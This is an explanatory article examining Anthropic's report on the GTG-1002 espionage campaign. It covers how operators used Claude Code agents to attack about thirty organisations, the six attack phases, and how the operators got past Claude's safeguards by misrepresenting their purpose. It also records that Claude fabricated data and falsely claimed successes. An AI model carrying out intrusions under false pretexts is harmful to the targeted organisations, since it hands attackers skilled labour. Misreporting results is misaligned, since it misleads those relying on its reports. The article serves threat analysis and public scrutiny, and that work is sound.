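# Anthropic's GTG-1002 report: a cyber espionage campaign run largely by AI agents

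## What did Anthropic report, and how did the operation work?

GTG-1002 is the name that Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, gave to a group of hackers who used Claude for espionage in September 2025. Anthropic detected the activity in the middle of that month, investigated for ten days and made it public on 13 November. The fullest account is its thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A web summary with the same title uses plainer language. Anthropic concluded that the group, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to target roughly thirty organisations and broken into a handful of them. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, Anthropic estimates.

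The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named none of them. After interviews with the company, The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the "handful" of successful intrusions at as many as four, and VentureBeat put it at four out of thirty. The Journal reported that the intruders stole sensitive information in some of these cases. Anthropic told the newspaper that the intruders had not broken into any part of the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

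Some accounts have exaggerated the campaign's scope. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise a careful piece, opens by claiming that the group breached at least thirty organisations, which is the number it tried to breach. At a congressional hearing a month later, several speakers treated the campaign as an attack on the United States. But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, said in his statement to the hearing that the targets belonged to foreign governments and global companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) reproduces his statement.

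### Some background

Threat intelligence is the work of identifying attackers, describing their methods and warning possible victims. Companies publish the results so that other defenders can recognise the same attacker on their own networks. These reports are usually based on examining a victim's machines or the malicious software left on them. Anthropic made the tool the attackers used, so its investigators could see what the operators asked of Claude and what Claude did in response. The company acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains as the company's internal label for actors who abuse AI.

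The operation used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent can work for long stretches with only occasional human input. The model takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result, chooses its next action and repeats the process. Besides writing code, Claude Code can run commands and use other software. It often uses that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A small program called an MCP server passes the model's requests to a web browser, for example, and returns the results. An engineer might use the same setup to find and fix faults in her own company's website.

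An ordinary intrusion happens in stages. The attacker first studies the target from a distance (reconnaissance) and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw that would let him in. He then uses the flaw to gain access (exploitation). Once inside, he gathers passwords and other credentials and uses them to move to other systems in the same network (lateral movement). Finally, he copies out the data he wants (exfiltration). Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that a well-funded state or a competent criminal organisation could manage every stage of a serious attack, but that lone or unskilled hackers mostly could not. Much of the work is slow and requires expertise.

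MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, lists more than twenty techniques in its entry for the GTG-1002 campaign. Human hackers also use almost all of them, including scanning networks, looking up accounts and reusing stolen credentials. The entry also lists obtaining access to an AI model as a separate technique.

### The operators, the framework and the copies of Claude

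The operators built a framework, software around Claude that assigned tasks, kept records and moved an operation from one phase to the next, so they did not have to type requests one at a time. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

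Inside the framework Claude had two jobs. As orchestrator, it broke an operation down into separate technical tasks. Other instances of Claude, the sub-agents, each took a task, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and returned the result. The framework kept track of what they had found and combined results from sessions that could stretch over several days, so that an operation could stop and start again without a person having to reconstruct where it had got to. It could also run against several targets at the same time, with a separate record for each. At the busiest point Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second. (The web summary at first gave this as thousands of requests per second, an error that Anthropic corrected the next day.)

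Anthropic's report is slightly unclear about where Claude ended and the framework began. It describes Claude in one paragraph as the "orchestration system" that divides up the attack, and in the next as an "execution engine" within a larger automated system whose own logic keeps the operation moving. Both could be true, since a model can plan the tasks while ordinary code keeps track of them. But the distinction affects how much of the campaign to credit to AI, because a sequence of steps that a programmer fixed in advance is a much older kind of automation.

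GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source software used by penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. These tools included network scanners and password crackers, and specialised MCP servers connected them to Claude. The group's own development effort went into combining existing tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

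The AI gave the operators extra labour. Klein told CyberScoop that he estimated the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Anthropic calls this kind of gain "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it.

### The six phases

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. At several approval points, a human operator reviewed Claude's findings and decided whether it should continue.

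In the first phase, human operators chose targets and entered them into the framework, which then set Claude to work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators got past that training by misrepresenting their purpose.

Reconnaissance came next, and Claude did it with very little guidance. It catalogued each target's systems, examined how users logged in and noted possible weak points, working on several organisations in parallel. In one of the successful intrusions, it also mapped the internal network and identified the most valuable systems, including databases. Mapping a network from the inside normally requires already having access, so the phases seem to be kinds of work more than a strict sequence. According to Klein, Claude sent back a list of its findings and did not start testing them until a person had reviewed the list.

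In the third phase, Claude looked for a way into the targets' systems. It tested weak points, researched how to exploit them, wrote code to do so and checked that the code would work. Then it wrote up its findings for the operator. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the break-in, which Claude then carried out. Most attacks presumably got no further than this phase, since Graham told the committee that the majority of the attempts failed.

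The fourth phase began when an attempt succeeded and an operator gave permission. Claude collected credentials from the compromised systems, worked out which other systems each one opened, and used them to move between systems. People had to check the credentials because Claude sometimes reported ones that did not work. They also decided whether Claude could enter the more sensitive systems.

Anthropic saw the most autonomy in phase five, data collection. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted their contents, identified proprietary information and sorted it by its intelligence value, work human analysts would ordinarily do. In the worked example for this phase, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator makes only one decision, at the end, after reviewing a summary, and that is to approve what the group will finally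 take. By then Claude has created a backdoor account for getting back in later, and the example lists no separate approval for that.

The sixth phase is documentation, though it ran alongside all the others. Without supervision, Claude kept structured notes on the systems it had found, the credentials and data it had collected and how far each attack had progressed. These notes let one operator take over from another. They may also have helped other teams, since Anthropic found evidence suggesting that the group handed its access to additional teams for longer-term operations once it had the intelligence it wanted. The report does not say what those teams did next.

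### The earlier "vibe hacking" case

Anthropic presented the GTG-1002 campaign as a step beyond a case it had published in August. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a cybercriminal, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and demanded ransoms from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude scanned for ways in, helped during live intrusions and wrote malware. It also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person describes the program they want and an AI writes it.

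In November, Anthropic stressed that GTG-1002's human operators stepped in far less often than those in the vibe hacking case, even though the attack was larger. In the earlier case, it wrote, people were still closely involved and directing operations. Because of this difference, the company called GTG-1002 the first documented cyberattack to run largely without human intervention at scale. It also called the campaign the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection, such as major technology companies and government agencies.

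The advance over GTG-2002 looks smaller next to what Anthropic published in August. Anthropic had already written that Claude Code was making both tactical and strategic decisions. The accompanying summary, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), reported that AI models were now carrying out sophisticated attacks, not merely advising on them. In one respect GTG-2002 gave the model more autonomy, because it let Claude decide which data to take, while GTG-1002's operators kept the final say on that. It is also unclear whether GTG-1002 did more damage, since it got into about four organisations, while GTG-2002 may have hit 17 or more.

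The engineering does seem new. As far as Anthropic described it, GTG-2002 was one criminal who used Claude Code with a file of standing instructions and went after whatever his internet scans turned up. GTG-1002 chose its targets in advance, and its system could pursue several of them at once, resume work from earlier sessions and involve a person only at set points. That is a real change in how attackers organise the work, although the claim to be first at "scale" depends on what one counts.

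### How Anthropic responded

The operators were users of Anthropic's product and had not broken into the company itself, which Graham had to explain more than once at the hearing. Anthropic caught them by monitoring how they used the product. An automated system raised the alarm, and human investigators took over. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm, so the campaign began around the start of September at the earliest. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham said the group had made a sophisticated and well-resourced effort to get round the company's safeguards.

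During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude heavily to get through the large amount of data. Anthropic also shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other leading AI developers, so they could look for the same activity on their own systems.

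Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers, the automated tools that flag suspicious use, and began work on prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It had responded to GTG-2002 in much the same way, with bans, shared indicators and a new classifier that it had begun to build for that type of activity. It is unclear whether that classifier helped catch GTG-1002 a few weeks later. In his written statement, Graham credits one of several detection systems but does not specify which.

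## How much of the hacking did the AI do without people?

Anthropic's central claim is that Claude did "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently". Tactical work means the hands-on part of an intrusion, such as scanning, writing exploit code and sorting through data, not choosing targets or deciding how far to go. The company put the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". In its web summary, it said people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

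Later accounts tend to drop the "perhaps" from Anthropic's estimate of four to six human decisions per campaign, and to misread what "per campaign" means. In the full report, a campaign begins when an operator enters a target, so the estimate seems to apply to each target. Thirty targets would then have needed up to 180 decisions, but the actual number would have been lower because most attacks failed before they reached the later approval points. Rob T. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, written for the security training organisation SANS, applies the estimate to the entire operation. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, gives the same impression. That reading implies far less human involvement than Anthropic's wording supports.

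Anthropic inferred the percentage from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It did not publish the underlying counts or explain how it calculated the percentage from them, so nobody outside the company can recompute it.

### What the percentage counts

Anthropic has given 80 to 90 per cent as the AI's share of several different quantities. The full report applies the figure to tactical work, and the web summary applies it to "the campaign". Logan Graham's written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security applies it to the campaign's tasks, and says that in the remaining 10 to 20 per cent operators reviewed Claude's output and directed it. Speaking to the committee, he described 80 to 90 per cent of the work "that previously required humans to do". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, restated this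 as a share of the "effort" in an intrusion.

These could be quite different numbers, because one task can take a second and another a day, and work that "previously required humans" excludes whatever ordinary scanners already did. But the AI's 80 to 90 per cent of tactical work and the humans' 10 to 20 per cent of total effort add up to 100, so Anthropic probably had one estimate in mind and described it loosely.

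The two worked examples in the full report allow a rough check. In the break-in example, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's share of the total time therefore ranges from just under 1 per cent (2 minutes out of 242, if the shortest review goes with the longest run) to about 14 per cent (10 minutes out of 70, if the longest review goes with the shortest run). In the data-collection example, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes, which again gives a range of about 1 to 14 per cent (5 minutes out of 365 to 20 out of 140). If short reviews went with short runs and long reviews with long ones, the operator's share was 3 to 5 per cent across the two examples.

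By the clock, then, people did rather less than Anthropic's estimate. Other measures give other answers:

| Measure | People's share |
|---|---|
| Time, in either of the two examples | 1 to 14 per cent |
| "Total effort", on Anthropic's estimate | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Labour, if one operator with Claude replaced a team of ten | about 10 per cent |
| Decisions to break in and to keep stolen data | all of them |

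Measuring by time overstates the AI's share of the work, since Claude can easily spend hours on dead ends. The human time is also uncertain, because Anthropic's records would not show an afternoon that an operator spent checking a result by hand. Counting decisions understates the AI's share, because a two-minute approval counts as much as hours of skilled work.

None of these measures includes building the framework, which Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the hardest part. The builders could plausibly have put in as many hours as Claude did. Claude worked at most ten hours in the two examples combined, and ten hours on each of thirty targets would come to 300 hours, about what one engineer works in eight weeks. This estimate is rough because the examples leave out some of Claude's work and Anthropic has not disclosed how long the framework took to build.

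The hours spent building the framework could reasonably be left out. The group had to build it only once, so the building time per target falls with every attack, and nobody counts whoever wrote a network scanner among the people who took part in a hack. The percentage is a reasonable guide to the labour the next attack would need, but a poor guide to how hard it was to make the first attack possible.

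### What the speed shows

Anthropic relies heavily on speed as evidence of autonomy, writing that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". But on 14 November 2025 it corrected the claimed rate from thousands of requests per second to several per second, roughly a thousandfold reduction. Technology Magazine (2026) still printed the old number in January, and Lee quoted it after the December hearing as Anthropic's own description.

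The corrected rate is much lower. At two requests a second, Claude would make 7,200 an hour. Many copies of Claude were working at once. Thirty copies each making one request every ten seconds would together make three a second, though none would be working faster than a busy person at a keyboard.

Still, an operator could not have typed every request and read every answer at that rate, so this was not somebody asking a chatbot for advice. But the rate doesn't show who or what chose each request. An ordinary network scanner can send hundreds of probes a second just by following the rules its programmer wrote. If GTG-1002's framework had fed Claude a fixed list of small jobs, the requests could have come at the same rate.

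Anthropic's other evidence is somewhat better. It found that Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, and inferred that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read. This fits the company's account that Claude sorted data by intelligence value, but it would also fit a model that only searched large files for passwords, which takes much less judgement. The most useful evidence would be a record of how Claude responded to unexpected events, such as whether it tried a different route after an attempt failed. Klein told VentureBeat that the activity was "like watching a machine pretending to be human", but Anthropic has not published such a record.

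The group's working hours, however, suggest that the system still needed people. Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly operated from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham's written statement mentions lunch breaks. Anthropic treats these habits as a clue to who the operators were. But if the software could run by itself, the operators would have had good reason to leave it running overnight. The simplest explanation is that work stopped when nobody was there to start the next job or approve the next step, though the operators may also have kept office hours to look like ordinary business users.

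### The work people still did

Klein has described the human role in two ways that seem at first to conflict. He told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks reprinted by Technology Magazine, that the hackers attacked "literally with the click of a button, and then with minimal human interaction". He said the operator would say things like "Yes, continue" or "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" To CyberScoop, he stressed the work of building the framework and the reviews between steps, and said that people were still needed: "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic."

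Both accounts can be true, because they mostly concern different periods. Engineers did the hard work before the attacks began, and the operators then had a fairly easy job. But an operator who asked "are you sure?" had spotted a likely mistake and sent Claude back to look again, which is more than giving it permission to go on. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or returned it for more work.

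Other evidence suggests that the framework mattered a great deal. IAPS, a policy institute, argues in its memo *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* that Claude Code could not have run such an operation without custom software around it. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* describes an experiment with Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers built to help language models attack test networks. With Incalmo, models fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, they failed almost completely. A model can therefore carry out most of the steps in an attack and still need software built by people to succeed.

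People also had to deal with Claude's mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It reported useless credentials and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The web summary mentions only occasional errors, while Graham told the committee that the models "frequently hallucinated", including by claiming success after failed attempts. Anthropic has not given an error rate, so it is hard to know how much checking the operators had to do.

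Some of these errors would have been easy to catch, since a false password fails as soon as someone tries it, and Claude did much of that testing itself. But when Claude exaggerated the importance of a stolen document, somebody who understood the subject had to read it. Anthropic wrote that the operators needed to validate all claimed results carefully. That is hard to reconcile with a review of five to twenty minutes after as much as six hours of data collection. Either the reviews were shallow, or the operators did much of their checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it.

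### The objections

Security researchers quickly challenged the percentage. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models would give attackers what they wanted 90 per cent of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense.

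Tentler's complaint about reliability was fair in 2025, but he misread the number. It is the share of the work that Claude did, including work it did badly. Anthropic never claimed that Claude succeeded or obeyed nine times in ten. The attackers also had an advantage over most users, because their framework adapted later requests to what Claude had already found.

A related objection is that agents could not yet carry out long tasks without human help. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent researchers found this in their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists typical failures: agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and could not recover from simple errors. GTG-1002's system seems well suited to an agent with these weaknesses. The framework kept the records,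 so Claude had less to keep track of, and the approval points let a person correct its mistakes. The researchers' experience is therefore compatible with Anthropic's account if "independently" means for a few hours at a time and within a structure that people had built.

Several critics also compared the campaign to Metasploit, a free toolkit that has automated parts of hacking since 2003. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, similarly said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the campaign looked more like "advanced automation than true autonomy". She thought existing frameworks and scripts could be similarly efficient. She is surely right about scanning networks and trying out passwords.

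The comparison works less well for the later stages. Metasploit runs the exploits its user selects, but it does not read an unfamiliar company's database and work out which parts an intelligence agency would want. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial" but that the AI's part in coordinating them was new.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote in a post quoted by CyberScoop that it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Anthropic's percentage doesn't measure this. If ordinary tools could have done half of the tactical work, Claude might still have done 80 to 90 per cent of it, but the finding would be much less important.

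The campaign's success rate was low, about 13 per cent. Ars Technica asked what good it does to remove people from an attack that mostly fails, and whether a more traditional approach would have worked better. No one can answer the second question, because nobody has published how many of the same thirty organisations a human team would have breached in the same few weeks. Seun Ajao, a lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected that Anthropic had overstated the AI's autonomy, but he told Live Science that the small number of successes was one of the details he found credible.

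The success rate has little bearing on how much of the work the AI did, since an operation can be almost entirely automated and still fail. It matters more for judging how capable the AI was, though an attacker will also care how much of their own time each failure takes. In Anthropic's example, approving a break-in took at most ten minutes. At that rate, approving break-ins at all thirty targets would have taken the operators no more than five hours, so a lot of attempts could fail without wasting much of their time.

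### What Claude Code could do in a controlled test

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, May 2025) gives some idea of what Claude Code could do a few months before the campaign. It tested eight agents on 25 real open-source software systems, using 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bug bounties (rewards for people who report vulnerabilities) of between $10 and $30,485 each. Every agent worked in an isolated copy of the system, with access to its source code, and had up to three attempts at each task.

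Agents were given three kinds of task. In "Detect", the agent had to find a flaw without hints. In "Exploit", it received a description of the flaw and had to write a working attack. In "Patch", it had to repair the flaw without breaking the software. An agent could not pass just by claiming success, which matters because Claude tends to do that. In the Exploit tasks, for example, the attack had to work on the flawed version of the software and fail on a repaired one.

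Claude Code, running on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at 2 of the 40 Detect tasks (5 per cent), 23 of the 40 Exploit tasks (57.5 per cent) and 35 of the 40 Patch tasks (87.5 per cent). The best score on Detect, by an OpenAI agent, was only 12.5 per cent. A simpler agent the researchers built around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its extended reasoning turned on, did better than Claude Code at exploiting flaws (67.5 per cent) and worse at repairing them (60 per cent). The software around a model can evidently affect the results here too.

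These results fit Anthropic's account fairly well. In spring 2025 Claude Code could usually turn a known weakness into a working attack but could rarely find a new one, and GTG-1002 relied on known methods. The test is also relevant to Tentler's complaint about refusals, because Zhang and colleagues recorded none from Claude Code, while OpenAI's two coding agents refused 11 to 14 per cent of the time. The researchers thought that prompts describing the work as ethical may have kept refusals rare among the other agents.

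The experiment also shows that a little human help can greatly improve agents' results. When the researchers told the agents what type of flaw to look for, the agents' total bounties for finding flaws rose from $9,700 to $18,705. A person can give a hint like that in seconds. If GTG-1002's operators gave Claude similar hints, they would have contributed far more to the result than their share of the time suggests.

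*BountyBench* can confirm only part of Anthropic's claim, though. Its agents had the source code, which an outside attacker often lacks, and they worked on one system at a time with no defenders watching. They did not have to move through a network or keep an operation going for days. But GTG-1002 had its own framework and probably a newer model, since Anthropic had released the first Claude 4 models in May. It could also look for an easy way into any of thirty organisations.

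The 2025 scores are now out of date. On 5 November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026) scored 80.36 per cent at finding and patching security bugs, though the scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ. Anthropic has also run its models on ExploitBench, a harder test of writing exploits in 41 software environments with known flaws. All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the GTG-1002 campaign, made any progress on the harder, later steps.

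Agents have also become better at long sequences of steps. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) cites an experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in which an AI attacker, facing no defender, fully compromised an enterprise-grade practice network in about 4 hours and a military-grade one in about 48. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that there were no reports of general-purpose AI carrying out a real attack from end to end. By July, one had been reported at the AI company Hugging Face, according to *BlueSTAR*.

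## What evidence supports the report, and who has been able to check it?

The public evidence for the GTG-1002 campaign is Anthropic's description of its own records. Anthropic has not published those records, and no victim, government or other security company appears to have confirmed the campaign from its own data.

The count of successful break-ins is hard to assess because Anthropic did not explain how its investigation "validated" the handful it reported. Claude sometimes claimed successes that had not happened, so its own reports would prove little. The output of the tools it ran would be much better evidence, especially if it contained a real company's records. Victims could also have confirmed break-ins when Anthropic contacted them.

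### What the report left out

Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their files. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same attackers have been there. Murray cites a recent advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign counterparts, which included detailed indicators.

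Anthropic's report includes no supporting evidence. It describes the attackers' tools only by type, such as network scanners, and contains no logs, prompts, code samples or names of victims. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, also found no mapping to MITRE ATT&CK and no explanation of how a security team could recognise an AI agent on its network. The report advises defenders only in very general terms, to experiment with AI in areas such as threat detection and learn what works for them.

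Two other companies had published more detail on similar cases a month earlier. The Stack cites a report by the security firm Volexity that included indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used AI, and an OpenAI report that mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK.

### Unhelpful or untrue?

Some critics doubted that the report was true, while others, including the British cybersecurity researcher Kevin Beaumont, complained that it was no use to defenders. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, Beaumont wrote that the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques it described. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) quotes him as saying that the operational impact should probably be zero. His criticism doesn't imply that the attack didn't happen. If anything, he took Anthropic's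 description of the tools at face value, since he could not otherwise have known that existing defences would catch them.

Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, because defenders would find it harder to learn from the case without them. She also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had stepped in or how reliable Claude's output had been.

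djnn went further and said the paper "smells like bullshit", partly because so little of it could be verified. According to BleepingComputer, some researchers and AI practitioners called the report "made up". The security researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", as heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports. These are much stronger accusations, and a lack of published proof is not enough to support them. None of these critics produced evidence that Anthropic had invented the campaign.

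Murray thought readers had to guess at much of what had happened, and he shared Dan Tentler's doubts about Claude's reliability. But he did not find the basic story surprising, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble ordinary programming.

Publishing indicators would have partly addressed both complaints. A company that found one of the attackers' addresses in its logs would have learned that it was a target, and could have confirmed publicly that the attack was real. But an internet address doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose the commands. Volexity had this problem with its own case. It concluded with high confidence that the group was using language models, based on clues such as nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns, but warned that no single piece of data could prove it.

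Outsiders could use a full set of indicators to confirm the intrusions, but they would need the logs of Claude's sessions to check Anthropic's main claim, which is about how much of the work Claude did.

### Sharing in private

Jacob Klein replied to critics by telling CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with the company.

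This partly answers Beaumont, because a large technology firm can check the systems of many customers at once, which may protect more people than a list that each organisation has to find and use itself. But organisations outside these agreements received no indicators to search for. The reply also leaves most of djnn's complaint unanswered, because the public can't see the indicators or what the recipients found when they used them.

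Klein didn't explain in the published interview why Anthropic kept the indicators private. One good reason to do so is that attackers can learn from published indicators which of their servers investigators have found. Another is that outsiders can sometimes use indicators to identify a victim. The first reason was probably weaker by November, since the group would have noticed in September that Anthropic was banning its accounts.

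Private sharing does make it less likely that Anthropic invented the campaign, because any of the victims, authorities or rival AI developers it says it contacted could have said publicly that they had heard nothing, or that they had followed up the traces and found nothing. Their silence is only weak evidence, however, because companies and governments often keep quiet about espionage.

### Was it the Chinese state?

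Anthropic has expressed different degrees of certainty about who was responsible. The full report, in its original wording, states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. Anthropic's web summary says the company assesses this "with high confidence", and Logan Graham used the same phrase in his written statement to Congress. The more careful wording is better because attribution is a judgement based on clues, and it can be wrong even when made with confidence.

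The most important clues are probably technical. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. Graham's statement, printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security, adds that the hidden network through which the operators reached Claude also held technical evidence. Such overlaps can be persuasive, depending on the details. For example, tools used in Operation Digital Eye, a 2024 campaign by suspected Chinese hackers, overlapped with those in two earlier campaigns. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* says that shared suppliers could explain this. Anthropic has not said which servers or earlier groups it meant.

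Klein also said that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. Only someone who knows the names of the thirty organisations can judge that, and many other governments would also want the files of foreign ministries and large technology companies.

The operators' habits are weaker evidence. They kept Chinese office hours and were inactive on a Chinese holiday. If these habits are genuine, they suggest where the operators lived, but not who employed them. China also shares its time zone with several other places, including Taiwan and Singapore.

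Knowing which holiday it was would narrow this down, but neither Klein nor Graham named it. China had no public holiday between the start of June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic dates the attacks it confirmed to September. The accounts may have been active for longer than those attacks, or Anthropic may have meant a minor holiday.

Klein said he could not disclose everything that had pointed the company to China. Investigators often withhold such details because a group that learns how it was recognised can change its habits, but this means readers have to take Anthropic's confidence on trust. In November 2025, Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution.

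It also quoted Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, who called the attribution "unfounded speculation" and said that China opposes all cyberattacks. His denial is weak evidence either way, since a government would probably say the same whether or not it was responsible. The published evidence is too limited to refute him.

### Why use an American model?

It seems odd for a Chinese spy agency to run its operations through an American company that monitors its users. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that in the hackers' position she would have built something in-house. She concluded that "they did want to be seen", perhaps to show Washington that China's hackers could do what people feared. At the hearing, Representative Andy Ogles suggested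 that China might have been testing how Anthropic would detect the operation.

Saade's theory is hard to reconcile with how much the operators did to hide. According to Graham, they disguised where their traffic came from and spread the work across many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. A group that wanted publicity had no need to do this, and it could not have known that Anthropic would publish anything. Saade might reply that a convincing message has to look like a real operation, but then almost any behaviour would fit her theory.

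Graham had a simpler explanation, which was that the group used Claude because American models were the best available. He attributed that to US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. His first claim is plausible, particularly since Claude Code was built for the kind of long technical tasks the group needed. OpenAI had also reported suspected Chinese hackers using its models, so GTG-1002 would not have been the only such group to take the risk.

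Getting caught may not have hurt the group much, either. According to Anthropic, it broke into several valuable targets before losing its accounts and some of its secrecy. The operators might also have been contractors without access to any models the Chinese state keeps for itself, though nobody has published evidence of that.

### The charge of self-interest

When the US senator Chris Murphy warned about the attack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source AI models regulated out of existence.

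Anthropic did use the case to argue for policies. At the hearing, Graham asked for more government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat intelligence, more use of AI by defenders and strict controls on chip exports. Some of these would help Anthropic commercially, since it sells its models to security companies and the chip controls hold back Chinese competitors. But Graham did not ask Congress to ban or restrict open-source models, so his testimony doesn't support LeCun's more specific claim. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models openly.

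Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason to check its claims, and it can help explain why the report stresses being "first" or leaves out awkward details, but it isn't evidence about whether someone broke into a chemical company in September 2025. The report also includes facts that an advertisement would probably have omitted, such as how the operators fooled Claude with a false story and how often Claude made things up. Still, a report that spies want to use Claude because it is so capable has some publicity value.

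Anthropic's record is a better guide to the report's reliability than its motives are. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then the company's head of information security, claimed in 2024 that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model seemed to have hallucinated both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. Together, this episode and the request rate that Anthropic had to correct in November 2025 give readers a reason to suspect exaggeration, but a much weaker reason to suspect that the company made up the campaign.

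### What the hearing added

The House hearing of 17 December 2025 was the best opportunity to question Anthropic in public. The committee had invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but Graham testified in his place. He testified under oath, which makes lying riskier but doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

Graham said Anthropic's detection used classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious material. He also cited evidence from the hidden network to support the attribution, but gave no details that others could check.

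Graham gave the least information about the government's role. Representative Josh Brecheen wanted to thank the part of the Department of Homeland Security that had worked with Anthropic, but Graham could not name one. When Representative Dale Strong asked what the department and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with that. He leads a team that tests models, so he may not have dealt with the authorities himself. Still, the hearing did not establish which agencies had received Anthropic's evidence or whether they agreed with its conclusions.

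No government official testified. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, discussed "the attack described by Anthropic" and what Google had seen of other hackers using AI, but offered no data of his own on GTG-1002. He also recalled that Chinese hackers had compromised Google in 2009 and that the company had spoken openly about it, so in that case the public heard from a victim.

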